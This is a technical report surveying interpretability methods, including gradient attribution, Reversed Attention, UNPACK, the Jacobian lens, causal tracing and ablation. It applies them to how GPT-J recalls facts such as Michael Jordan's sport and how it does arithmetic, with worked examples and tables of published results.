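Gradients can also show which attention heads matter for carrying information from "Jordan" to "of". In *Reversed Attention*, Katz and Wolf (2024) examined the gradient of the loss with respect to each head's raw attention scores. Like the attention weights, this gradient has one entry for each pair of tokens. It shows which scores training would raise or lower to make the target more likely. Katz and Wolf ranked heads by the overall magnitude of this gradient, averaged over 25 examples.

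To test the ranking, they switched off all heads, turned them back on in ranked order, and measured average accuracy along the way. They compared it with causal mediation, here switching off one head at a time and measuring the effect. The main text reports results for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but an appendix includes GPT-J. The GPT-J results for plain questions, and for the same questions after ten worked examples, were:

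| Task | Causal mediation, plain | Reversed Attention, plain | Causal mediation, ten examples | Reversed Attention, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Country's capital | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Company's headquarters | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Landmark's country | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Past tense | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
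| Product's maker | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Causal mediation did better on four of the six tasks with plain questions, including the one closest to the Jordan prompt. With ten examples, Reversed Attention did better on five. It also takes much less compute, needing one forward and one backward pass per example, whereas causal mediation needs a forward pass for each of GPT-J's 448 heads. But Katz and Wolf ranked only attention heads, so their results don't show which feed-forward layers supplied the information that the heads moved.

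### Keeping only the important connections

Some methods trace a prediction backwards without gradients. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive program that starts from the final state and measures how much each attention connection and feed-forward layer contributed to it. The program discards connections below a threshold set by the user, moves down to the states that the remaining ones came from, and repeats until it reaches the embeddings. Clicking on a remaining feed-forward layer shows the neurons that contributed most. Tufanov and colleagues report that the program is about 100 times as fast as typical methods based on replacing activations.

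The program uses a method called information flow routes, which measures importance by size. If z is a sum of vectors and zᵢ is one of them, the importance of zᵢ is

max(0, ‖z‖ − ‖z − zᵢ‖)

divided by the total of this quantity over all the vectors in the sum. Here ‖z‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in z. The target token doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same for " basketball" and " football". The measure also can't go below zero. If earlier layers add up to (5, 2) and a feed-forward layer adds (−1, 0), the sum shrinks from 7 to 6 and the layer's importance is zero. A layer that suppresses a token by erasing what earlier layers wrote could therefore disappear from the graph.

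The program supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models by default, and users can add others. Adding GPT-J would probably require changes to the code, because the program relies on a state between each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. GPT-J runs those parts in parallel, so it has no such state.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, used the same measure to split a feed-forward layer's influence into a direct and a propagated part. The direct part is the layer's share of the state at the last position. To calculate the propagated part, they multiplied the layer's share of the state at each earlier position by how much the next layer's attention drew from that position, then added up the results. If feed-forward layer 5 accounts for 0.3 of the state at "Jordan", and attention in layer 6 draws 0.2 of the state at "of" from "Jordan",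 then "Jordan" adds 0.06 to the propagated part.

This covers only one further layer. If the head that moves the information is in layer 15, the propagated part for layer 5 leaves it out. Xu and colleagues wanted to estimate whether a model knows an answer, and a rough measure of how much its feed-forward layers shape the final state may be enough for that. Their split has no sign and isn't tied to a target token, so it can't replace a trace of " basketball".

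### Dividing credit among paths

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, introduced UNPACK, which keeps the sign and starts from a chosen token. It needs one forward pass and then works backwards by division:

1. Give each component a credit equal to its direct contribution to the token's logit, after subtracting the average over the vocabulary.
2. Divide a feed-forward layer's credit among its neurons according to how much each one added to the layer's output in the relevant direction. Neurons that pushed the other way get negative credit.
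3. Divide each neuron's credit among the earlier components that produced its input.
4. Divide a head's credit among the positions it read from. Then split each share equally between the head's query, its key and its value (the content that it copied), and trace each of the three back to earlier components.
5. Repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

In the example at the start of this section, one path would run from the embedding of "Jordan" through feed-forward layer 5, the head in layer 15 and feed-forward layer 21 to the logit. Unlike RelP, UNPACK can credit layer 5 for increasing the head's attention to "Jordan" through the key.

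Dividing credit in proportion can produce enormous shares when positive and negative parts nearly cancel. UNPACK prevents this by setting a minimum size for the denominator. Suppose a neuron has a credit of 2 and two earlier components added +3 and −1 to its input. Dividing by their sum would give them credits of 3 and −1. UNPACK instead divides by 3.2, which is 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, and gives them 1.9 and −0.6. These no longer add up to 2, so the credits of all the paths don't add up exactly to the logit. Without the minimum, UNPACK's rankings of input tokens were no better than chance in a test on 15 prompts.

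Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK's results with circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small by replacing activations. For sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", earlier work had identified three connections between groups of attention heads. Among attention heads from layer 2 onwards, UNPACK found the expected group in at least 95% of cases for each connection, with a median rank of 3 or better.

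A second task is closer to recalling a fact about Jordan, because information has to travel from feed-forward layers at an earlier position. After text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Earlier work found that seven attention heads read the output of feed-forward layers 2 to 4 at the position of "32". When Chen and colleagues excluded the embeddings and the first layer from the ranking, the highest-ranked of these three layers came second among about 20 possible sources for a typical head. With those included, it came ninth among 31 to 39.

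The first layer ranks highly on almost every prompt. When Chen and colleagues changed the Alice and Bob sentences so that no name repeated, heads known to matter in layers 3 to 7 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. They suggest that the first layer acts like a bias, contributing to every prompt whatever the task. The same may well be true of GPT-J, since its first feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding. A comparison prompt is therefore needed to tell whether a high credit for layer 1 has anything to do with basketball.

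Chen and colleagues also tested how well UNPACK ranks input tokens by importance. They zeroed the tokens' embeddings in order of importance and then in reverse order, and measured the area between the two probability curves. Over 300 sentences, UNPACK scored 0.085 and information flow routes 0.084, against −0.001 for a random ranking. UNPACK is therefore hardly any better than information flow routes at finding important words, but it has the advantage of giving signed paths for a particular token. They ran parts of their evaluation on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but not on GPT-J.

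### The usual effect of an early state

All the methods so far depend on what happened on one prompt. The Jacobian lens instead reads an intermediate state by the effect that such a state usually has. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how small changes in a layer's state affect the final state at the same position and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

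J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies a state by J(l) and then applies the final normalisation and output matrix. The logit lens does the same without J(l).

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write the lens as one direction per token and layer. In this report's notation, the direction for target t is J(l)ᵀu(t). The dot product of this direction with a feed-forward layer's output is an averaged counterpart of the direct score, before dividing by a normalisation factor. This dot product can be positive or negative even at "Jordan", because J(l) includes effects on later positions.

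Computing the whole matrix for GPT-J takes 4,096 backward passes per prompt, one for each number in the final state. For a single target token, sending u(t) backwards from every position at once and averaging the results takes only one pass per prompt and covers all layers. After that, reading a state requires no more gradients. The *jacobian lens* collection on Hugging Face has lenses already fitted to specific models.

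Averaging can also hide effects that occur only in certain contexts. If a head moves information from "Jordan" to "of" only in sentences about sport, its effect nearly vanishes in an average over ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues found the readings noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, which in GPT-J would be layers 1 to 9. The lens also performed poorly in the attempted replication on GPT-2. Gong and colleagues extended it to answers of several tokens and used it on five newer models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On average, their method ranked the intended concept in its top ten for 36.6% of test prompts.

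### Costs and uses

The table shows the computation needed for the six-token Jordan prompt on GPT-J. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Method | Passes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 1 forward | What did each component add straight to the target's logit? |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Roughly how would the score change if an activation came from another prompt? |
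| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 2 forward, up to 29 backward | Which neurons might the ordinary estimate have missed? |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | About 10 forward, 10 backward for each set of activations changed together | The same as attribution patching, with less error from saturation |
| RelP | 1 forward, 1 backward; more for connections between neurons | Which neurons led to the score, given where the model attended? |
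| Reversed Attention | 1 forward, 1 backward | Which heads' attention would training change most? |
| Information flow routes | 1 forward | Which components make up most of the final state, whatever the target? |
| UNPACK | 1 forward, plus the division of credit | Which paths built up or reduced the target's score? |
| Jacobian lens, one target | About 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward once, then 1 forward | Does a state like this usually lead the model to produce the target? |
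| Replacing every feed-forward output | 168 forward, plus 1 for each of the two prompts | How does the score actually change? |

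## Corrupting the prompt and restoring activations

Causal tracing changes an activation and measures the result, whereas gradients only estimate it. Because all later layers respond to the change, causal tracing can detect the contribution of the feed-forward layers at "Jordan", which direct attribution misses.

### The three runs

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the target " Seattle". It takes three runs:

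1. **Clean run.** Run the prompt normally and save the activations. " Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here the four pieces of "The Space Needle", and leave the other tokens alone. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but overwrite one activation, at one position and layer, with its saved value. The later layers compute as usual from there.

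The restoration effect, which papers call the indirect effect, is the difference between the last two runs:

restoration effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

The difference between the first two, 0.922 here, is the total effect. Dividing one by the other gives the fractional form:

fraction restored = [p(restored) − p(corrupted)] / [p(clean) − p(corrupted)]

Suppose that restoring some activation brings " Seattle" back to 0.46. The restoration effect is 0.459, and the fraction is 0.459/0.922, or about 0.50.

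The fraction makes it easier to compare facts or models that start from different probabilities. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it because the damage done by the noise varied widely between models. But the fraction can take extreme values when the noise does little damage. If the clean probability is 0.05, the corrupted one 0.04 and the restored one 0.06, the fraction is 2, and a few such facts can dominate an average. One can leave these facts out, or divide the average restoration effect by the average total effect.

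The restored activation can be the whole state after a layer or only the output of one feed-forward or attention layer. For whole states, two results are known in advance and are good tests of the code. Restoring the final state at the last position always gives a fraction of 1, because the model computes its prediction from that state alone. Restoring a state at a position before the subject always gives 0, because the noise never reached it.

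A layer's feed-forward output can carry information that earlier layers computed. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the model computed the saved output from clean activations in those layers. If restoring the output of layer 10 brings back " Seattle", that output contains useful information about the Space Needle. Layer 10 may have retrieved this information itself or passed on what layer 6 retrieved.

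The restoration effect reduces to direct attribution for feed-forward layer 28 at the last position, because no later layer processes its output. Restoring that output changes the target's logit by the layer's direct contribution in the clean run minus its direct contribution in the corrupted run, apart from the change in σ.

### The first traces, on GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports the original experiment, on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly and ran each one with ten samples of noise. The noise cut the right answer's average probability from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The table shows the average restoration effects at their peaks:

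| What they restored | Position | Peak layer | Restoration effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole state | Last subject token | 16 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten feed-forward outputs | Last subject token | 18 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | – | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | 33 | 8.0 | 43% |

The paper counts layers from 0, so the layers in the table are one higher than in the original.

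Restoring a single feed-forward or attention output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at a time. The 8.7 points for one state are therefore not directly comparable to the 6.6 points for ten feed-forward outputs. The feed-forward and attention figures both come from windows of ten layers, so they can be compared, and at the last subject token restoring feed-forward outputs had about four times the effect of restoring attention outputs.

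From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name retrieve information the model learned about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies that information to the last prompt token. The strong effects in the middle layers at the subject were a new finding, while those at the last prompt token were expected.

Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. Restoring the best window of ten feed-forward layers, chosen separately for each prompt, brought the answer's average probability to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Restoring the single best location across all prompts brought it to only 15.0%. Part of this gap must arise because the decisive layers or tokens differ between facts. Part of it is chance, because picking the best of hundreds of windows for each prompt will select some that look good by luck.

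### The traces of GPT-J

Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J with the same prompts, leaving out those it completed with a different word. The results looked much like GPT-2 XL's. The decisive states were at the last subject token, where feed-forward layers had a large effect, and attention had the larger effect at the last prompt token.

The main difference from GPT-2 XL was that attention mattered more in the earliest layers at the last subject token. The paper suggests that GPT-J's attention layers may store more of the facts, or that GPT-J may have to combine the parts of a name within a layer or two because it has only 28 layers.

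The second explanation fits GPT-J's parallel design. "Jordan" on its own could equally refer to the country, and the feed-forward layer in layer 2 is the first that can use information attention has moved from "Michael". Any feed-forward layer that retrieves facts about the athlete therefore depends on attention from at least one layer earlier.

### Freezing the feed-forward layers

Restoring a whole state doesn't show whether the state already contained the answer or later layers at the same token still had to compute it. Meng and colleagues tested this on GPT-J in their paper on MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once. They used 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly, again with ten noise samples for each fact.

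For each layer, they restored the state at the last subject token under three conditions. In the first, they let all later layers respond normally. In the second, they froze the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so these layers couldn't respond to the restored state. In the third, they froze the attention outputs instead.

Freezing the feed-forward outputs greatly reduced the effect of restoring early states, while freezing the attention outputs hardly changed the curve. The reduction was smaller after layer 8, in the paper's numbering. Meng and colleagues chose to edit layers 3 to 8, where it was largest.

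These layer numbers count from 0. The MEMIT paper gives layer 5 as the GPT-J default for ROME, an earlier editing method, while Hase and colleagues, who count from 1, call it layer 6. In their numbering, MEMIT's range is layers 4 to 9, and the gap shrinks after layer 9.

Suppose, for example, that restoring the state after layer 3 raises the answer's probability by 20 points, but by only 5 points with the feed-forward layers frozen. The 15-point gap depends on feed-forward layers above layer 3. If restoring the state after layer 9 gives 20 points normally and 18 with the layers frozen, only 2 points depend on feed-forward layers above layer 9. The important feed-forward layers would then be 4 to 9. The exact ends of this range are a matter of judgement, because the gap at a given layer is evidence about the layers above it.

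The gap would narrow to some extent in any model, because restoring a higher state leaves fewer frozen layers above it. At layer 28 there are none, so the gap must be zero. The evidence is therefore the large gap in the early layers and how soon it closes. A frozen feed-forward layer not only stops helping but also adds the output it computed from the scrambled name, which may push the prediction the wrong way. Frozen attention layers also add corrupted outputs, yet they produced almost no gap, which suggests that corrupted outputs alone don't explain the feed-forward result.

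Meng and colleagues also took the attention result to suggest that attention is not an important part of recall at the subject. This test is weak evidence about whether attention combines the subject's names. The runs restore only the state at "Jordan" and leave "Michael" scrambled, so attention at "Jordan" cannot fetch clean information from "Michael" whether or not its output is frozen. If attention had already combined the two names in the clean run, the restored state includes the result. The early attention in GPT-J's traces could therefore be essential for identifying the subject without affecting the result of this test.

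### How much noise to add

The usual noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. If the numbers in an embedding vary around zero, the noisy vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with the original. If the noise had the same standard deviation as the embeddings, the similarity would be 0.71. Even 0.32 is far above chance for vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the noise obscures the name without completely erasing it.

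The amount of noise therefore matters a great deal. When Meng and colleagues cut it to one standard deviation on GPT-2 XL, the total effect was so small that they had trouble seeing any restoration effects. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that even slightly less noise than the original amount can let the model recover the right answer. Uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations worked but had smaller effects, which isn't surprising because its standard deviation is only about 1.7 times that of the embeddings.

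Published GPT-J traces use different amounts of noise. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gives a value of 0.025 for GPT-J, while Hase and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.094. If both numbers are standard deviations, the second is nearly four times as large. Two GPT-J curves may differ because of the noise level alone, so plots should include the noise level and the total effect.

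Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject to test whether the last subject token stands out only because it is the last one with noise on it. The effects became somewhat smaller, but the last subject token still stood out.

### Noise or a different subject

One can also corrupt the prompt by swapping the subject for another of the same length, instead of adding noise. For example, Zhang and Nanda pair "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with the same sentence about Don Shula. Both prompts have eight tokens, and the answers are " baseball" and " football". The clean run uses one prompt, the corrupted run uses the other, and everything else stays the same.

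On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the feed-forward layers around layer 17 at the last subject token. The peak was not prominent when subjects were swapped instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap, for both probability and logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings because such embeddings did not occur in training. They found signs of this in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary described earlier. Certain attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the output, and on intact sentences they put 0.58 of their attention on it. When the researchers swapped a name, the heads still attended strongly to one name, but it was the wrong one. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21.

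They then restored the signals that determine which name these heads ignore. This brought the normalised logit difference, where 1 means full recovery, back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise. So restoring the right component may not recover the answer if noise has damaged other parts that the component relies on.

The peaks are probably higher with noise for a second reason. Swapping one athlete for another keeps the information that the subject is an athlete, so restoring an activation can only bring back what distinguishes the two. Noise also removes the more general information, so restoring that information adds to the measured effect too. Neither curve is wrong, but the swap comes closer to identifying which layers hold Jordan's sport specifically.

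It is hard to predict how the corruption method will affect the results. Zhang and Nanda restored single feed-forward outputs at the last token of arithmetic prompts in GPT-J. For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers concentrated the effect more sharply than adding noise did, by up to a factor of four, the opposite of their finding for facts. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

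They recommend swapping in another subject of the same length, or adding noise if none is available. Noise remains common. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), which studies models that route each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks, still adds noise of three standard deviations to the subject. It measures recovery by the logit difference instead of the probability. It also selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another, which guards against picking a peak that arose by chance.

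### Restoring several layers at once

Restoring a single feed-forward output often has little effect, so many published curves show the effect of restoring several adjacent layers at once. With a window of five, for example, the value plotted at layer 8 comes from restoring layers 6 to 10 together.

Restoring a window of adjacent layers together widens the peaks in the curve. If only layer 8 matters, a window of one layer produces a spike at layer 8. A window of five produces a plateau five layers wide, because every window centred on layers 6 to 10 includes layer 8. A broad hump in a windowed curve is therefore not evidence that the fact is spread over many layers.

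Restoring a window of layers can also reveal effects that restoring single layers doesn't. Suppose the answer returns only if layers 6 and 9 are both clean. Restoring either one alone does nothing, but the five-layer windows centred on layers 7 and 8 each contain both and show the full effect.

Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. In GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects. In the other settings they tried, the window peak was typically at least 20% higher. The peak from single layers, around layer 16, was fairly weak. They suggest that the layers in a window may act partly together, and that restoring them together also keeps corrupted information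 from flowing through the window.

When effects are measured in probability, some of the excess comes from converting logits to probabilities. Suppose each of five layers adds 1 to the target's logit, and the corrupted probability is 0.001. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 0.0017, so the five single effects sum to 0.009. Restoring all five together raises it by 0.128, about 15 times as much, even though the layers don't interact. In logits, the summed single effects and the joint effect are both 5.

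Near the ends of the network, part of the window falls outside the model. Hase and colleagues explain that, for GPT-J with a window of ten, the value at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over layers 1 to 4. In their data, the peaks of individual facts clustered at layers 5 and 24, and moved towards layers 1 and 28 with smaller windows.

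Layer 5 is within the range of 4 to 9 that Meng and colleagues chose for editing, so a windowed peak there weakly supports that range. The frozen-layer test avoids this problem because it restores one state at a time. A ten-layer window is also coarser on GPT-J, where it covers 36% of the layers, than on GPT-2 XL, where it covers 21%. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are too small to see.

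### Why suppression is hard to see

Probability is a poor measure of suppression here too, because it can't fall below zero. In the Space Needle example, restoring an activation can raise the probability of " Seattle" by up to 0.999 but lower it by at most 0.001.

As before, the logit difference avoids this problem. One can also start from the clean run and replace one activation with its corrupted version. If the original activation was suppressing " Seattle", its probability should rise. The table compares the two directions for layers whose clean output adds 2 to the logit of " Seattle", or subtracts 2, relative to their corrupted output. It assumes that nothing else changes:

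| Experiment | Layer that promotes " Seattle" | Layer that suppresses " Seattle" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the clean output into the corrupted run (start: 0.001) | +0.0063 | −0.0009 |
| Put the corrupted output into the clean run (start: 0.923) | −0.30 | +0.066 |

The suppressing layer's effect on probability is about 75 times as large starting from the clean run as from the corrupted run. It still looks smaller than the promoting layer's because the probability can't rise above 1. In logits, all four effects are the same size.

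Even a clearly negative restoration effect doesn't prove that a layer suppresses the target, because the effect measures the layer's clean output relative to its corrupted one. If the layer adds 1 to the target's logit in the clean run but 2 in the corrupted run, restoring the clean output lowers the logit by 1, although the layer promotes the target in both runs. Comparing the layer's direct contributions in the two runs shows whether this has happened, at least at the last position.

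Noise can also give a component's measured effect a misleading sign. In GPT-2 small, one attention head in the first layer helps the model pick "Mary" by signalling that "John" appears twice. This head appeared to hurt the right answer when Zhang and Nanda used noise, but not when they swapped names. They think the noise disrupted the head directly, since the head takes the noisy embeddings as input.

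Meng and colleagues show some negative cases in GPT-2 XL. When the model recalls that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo, the state at "Electric" has a negative effect, and the decisive states are at "Mitsubishi". The pattern is similar for "Windows Media Player", where "Windows" leads the model to Microsoft. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model seems to rely mostly on the title "Madame". In GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model from EleutherAI, states before the last subject token had negative effects even on average.

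For some facts, the last subject token is therefore the wrong one to trace. A curve averaged over many facts at that token mixes cases like "Electric" with cases where the token is decisive, and telling them apart requires tracing the other subject tokens.

### Memorised phrases and arithmetic

The curves also depend on the task. An informal comparison on GPT-2 XL used about 40 prompts, some of them factual and others the beginnings of phrases that the model had probably memorised. Restoring states at the noisy token worked in the lower layers, and restoring states at the last token worked in the higher ones. The layers where the effect moved from one to the other differed by type of prompt:

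| Type of prompt | Example | Approximate layers of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | ".co." → "uk" | 7–13 |
| Common English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" → " encyclopedia" | 15–22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" → " Cardiff" | 25–35 |

One plausible explanation is that the model can complete a fixed string from the raw tokens but needs earlier layers to build up a richer representation of the subject before it can recall a fact. But the fixed strings were also easier for the model and tended to have fewer words between the noisy token and the end. A few checks suggested that this distance mattered little, but the difference in difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation with so few prompts.

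In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave GPT-J arithmetic questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" after two worked examples. They corrupted the prompt by swapping the numbers instead of adding noise, and restored one feed-forward or attention output at a time.

Three places had large effects: the first feed-forward layer at the two numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and feed-forward layers 19 and 20 at the last token. (If these layer numbers count from 0, each is one higher in the numbering used here.) This broadly fits the sequence that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for addition.

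To check that the late feed-forward layers produce the answer, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The early feed-forward layers at the numbers still had large effects, as expected if they represent the numbers. The late feed-forward layers lost most of their effect, which suggests that their outputs represent the result.

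They then measured what share of all the feed-forward effects came from the upper half of the network at the last token, using a logarithmic scale for each effect:

| GPT-J task | Share from late feed-forward layers at the last token |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with digits | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic with number words | 27.8% |
| Arithmetic, both questions with the same answer | 4.4% |
| Finding a number stated in the prompt | 8.7% |
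| Factual questions | 4.2% |

On factual questions, the largest effects were in early feed-forward layers at the subject, consistent with the traces by Meng and colleagues. A layer curve for GPT-J therefore describes only the kind of task traced. The late feed-forward layers would look central if only sums were traced, but unimportant if only capital cities were.

These percentages come from the measure that Zhang and Nanda criticised for dividing by a tiny probability. Taking the logarithm reduces the problem, and Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they measured differences in log-probability. The contrast between tasks is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

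The 4.2% is also compatible with late feed-forward layers adding a lot to the logit of a factual answer. In the factual questions, both subjects had the same kind of answer, such as a country. A late layer that raises the logits of all countries equally would have the same output in both runs, so restoring it would change nothing, but direct attribution could still show that it contributes a lot to the answer's raw logit.

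Two tasks that use the same layer may use different parts of it. Stolfo and colleagues restored each of the 4,096 coordinates of layer 19's output separately and compared the 400 with the largest effects on each task. (They call these coordinates neurons, but they are not the layer's 16,384 hidden units.) Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50% of their top coordinates. Arithmetic and finding a number in the prompt shared 22–23%, while arithmetic and factual questions shared only 9–10%, about as much as expected by chance.

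## Testing a peak or trough by switching components off

Suppose GPT-J's layer curve for " basketball" peaks at feed-forward layer 21 and has a trough at layer 28. Ablation tests whether the prediction depends on either layer by removing that layer's output from an otherwise normal run and computing the later layers from what remains. Causal tracing instead tests whether restoring a clean activation is enough to bring the answer back in a damaged run.

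Removing a layer that promotes the target should lower the target's logit, and removing a layer that suppresses it should raise the logit. If no later component responds and the final normalisation's divisor σ stays the same, the change is

expected change = contribution of the replacement − contribution of the original output

Replacing a layer's output with zero should lower the chosen token's logit by 4 if the layer contributes +4, and raise it by 3 if the layer contributes −3.

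To test a peak in direct contributions, one should remove a layer's output only at the last position, "of". Removing layer 21's output at every position would also change how the model processes "Michael Jordan", and that change could itself lower the logit.

### Zero, the average, or another prompt's output

Researchers commonly replace a layer's output with a vector of zeros, the layer's average output over many prompts, or its output on one other prompt. These replacements can give very different results. In this invented example, layer 21 contributes +4.0 to " basketball" on the Jordan prompt, +1.5 on average and +0.5 on a prompt about a tennis player. Layer 28 contributes −3.0, −2.8 and −2.9 in the same three cases.

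| Replacement | Change after removing layer 21 | Change after removing layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4.0 | +3.0 |
| Average output | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Output on the tennis prompt | −3.5 | +0.1 |

Layer 28 lowers " basketball" by about the same amount on every prompt, so only zeroing reveals the suppression. The other two replacements measure what a layer does differently on the Jordan prompt than on other prompts, which is usually more interesting.

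Replacing the layer's output with its output on another prompt keeps the model closest to its normal states, because the layer produced that vector on real text. The combination can still be unusual, since everything else in the state comes from the Jordan prompt. An average may be a vector the layer never produces, and it tends to be short because the parts that differ between prompts cancel. Zeroing usually disturbs the model most, because it also removes whatever the layer adds on every prompt.

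Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared the three replacements on an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small model with GPT-J's parallel design. Among the 2% of tokens that the head promoted most, σ got smaller on 91% when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on 100% when they used zeros.

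A smaller σ makes all the remaining contributions larger. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token. No later attention or feed-forward layer could have caused the rise, so it came entirely from the normalisation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation fixed.

Using another prompt adds noise, because a single replacement may happen to favour the target or its rival. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation and found that the results varied a lot between them. Doing the same for all 28 feed-forward layers of GPT-J takes 420 short forward passes, plus one for each replacement prompt.

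Layer 1's feed-forward block receives only the current token. Its output at "of" is the same in every prompt that ends in "of", so replacing it with the output from another such prompt changes nothing. Zeroing it would probably damage almost any prediction. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted whole layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones. The models typically kept 72–95% of their accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues think this layer extends the embedding, especially in Pythia, whose first feed-forward layer also receives only the current token. They didn't test GPT-J, but the same reasoning applies to it. A large drop after zeroing layer 1 therefore doesn't show that the layer has anything to do with basketball.

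### Controls

Removing almost any part of a model does some damage, so an ablation result needs something to compare it with. For layers, the simplest control is to remove each of the other 27 in turn. If removing layer 21 lowers the logit difference by 1.5 and removing a typical layer lowers it by 1.3, layer 21 isn't unusually important, despite its peak.

For neurons, the usual control is to switch off the same number of random neurons from the same layers. This control can be too weak because many neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt, so switching off random ones may remove much less from the residual stream than switching off the chosen ones. A stricter control is to switch off random neurons whose updates are about as large as those of the chosen neurons.

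It also helps to measure other tokens and other prompts. If removing layer 21 lowers " football" as much as " basketball", the layer probably promotes sports in general. If predictions about capital cities also fail, the removal may have broken the model.

### Removing arithmetic neurons from GPT-J

The most detailed neuron ablation on GPT-J concerns arithmetic. In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) worked mainly on Llama-7B but repeated their experiments on GPT-J. They first switched off one attention head at a time. Switching off one head in layer 14 cut GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit subtraction from 78.6% to 41.8%, but on two-digit addition only from 97% to 94%.

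They then used the log-probability measure from their earlier work to find the feed-forward neurons that lost the most importance when this head was off. They removed the top neurons and measured accuracy on subtraction. In a second test, they kept the top neurons and removed the others in the later feed-forward layers.

| Neurons at the top of the list | Fall in accuracy without them | Fall in accuracy without the others |
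|---|---|---|
| 99 | 58.4% | 37.5% |
| 50 | 45.9% | 50% |
| 30 | 33.4% | 54.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 25% | 95.9% |

The 99 neurons are about 0.02% of GPT-J's feed-forward neurons, so a 58.4% fall in accuracy is large. But they are not enough on their own, since accuracy still fell by 37.5% when they were the only late neurons left. In Llama-7B, on one-digit addition and subtraction, removing the top 99 left no correct answers, while removing the others reduced accuracy by only 3.9%. Either GPT-J spreads the calculation over more neurons than Llama-7B does, or two-digit problems need more neurons.

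The GPT-J percentages are rough. They are all close to multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test set of about 24 questions. Yu and Ananiadou also report no random control for GPT-J. They ran one on Llama-7B, but for a different group of neurons, in the first 16 layers. Removing the 1,953 chosen neurons cut accuracy by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

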